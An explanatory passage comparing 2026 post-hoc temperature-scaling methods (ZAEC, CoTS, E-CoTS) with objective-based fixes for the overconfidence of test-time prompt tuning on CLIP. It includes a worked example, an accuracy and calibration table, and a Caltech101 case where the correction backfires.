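Earlier fixes for TPT's overconfidence, such as C-TPT, O-TPT and A-TPT, add a term to its objective to spread the class vectors apart. Two methods from 2026 instead correct the confidence after adaptation, using unadapted CLIP as the reference. Both divide the class scores by a temperature, which changes the probabilities but not their order, so accuracy stays the same.

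Jiang and colleagues' method, ZAEC, acts only if adaptation has lowered the entropy of the prediction for an image, and picks the smallest temperature that restores the original entropy. Suppose CLIP gives two classes probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and adaptation changes them to (0.1, 0.9). A temperature of 5.4 turns these into (0.4, 0.6), which keeps the new answer but restores the original uncertainty. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, where unadapted CLIP has an average calibration error of 5.0%, ZAEC reduced the error from 12.1% to 5.6% for TPT, from 10.9% to 5.6% for TDA and from 28.5% to 8.2% for TPS.

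CoTS, from Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, matches the confidence of the leading class instead of the entropy, using several confident views to find the temperature. A variant, E-CoTS, also averages the predictions over views. These are the averages on the same four sets:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.22 | 4.98 |
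| TPT | 60.74 | 11.90 |
| TPT with C-TPT | 59.25 | 6.67 |
| TPT with O-TPT | 57.51 | 4.97 |
| TPT with A-TPT | 58.20 | 4.34 |
| TPT with CoTS | 60.74 | 5.30 |
| TPT with E-CoTS | 62.95 | 5.38 |

O-TPT restores CLIP's calibration but loses nearly all of TPT's accuracy gain, whereas CoTS keeps the whole gain. The extra accuracy of E-CoTS comes mostly from ImageNet-A, where it adds 6.1 points. This is consistent with the evidence that confident views are especially useful on that dataset.

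Both corrections depend on the unadapted model's confidence being a good reference. On Caltech101, a dataset of images of everyday objects, unadapted CLIP is underconfident. The adaptation method DPE made it more confident, which lowered its calibration error from 5.1% to 1.7%. ZAEC then undid that change, which raised the error to 5.4%.
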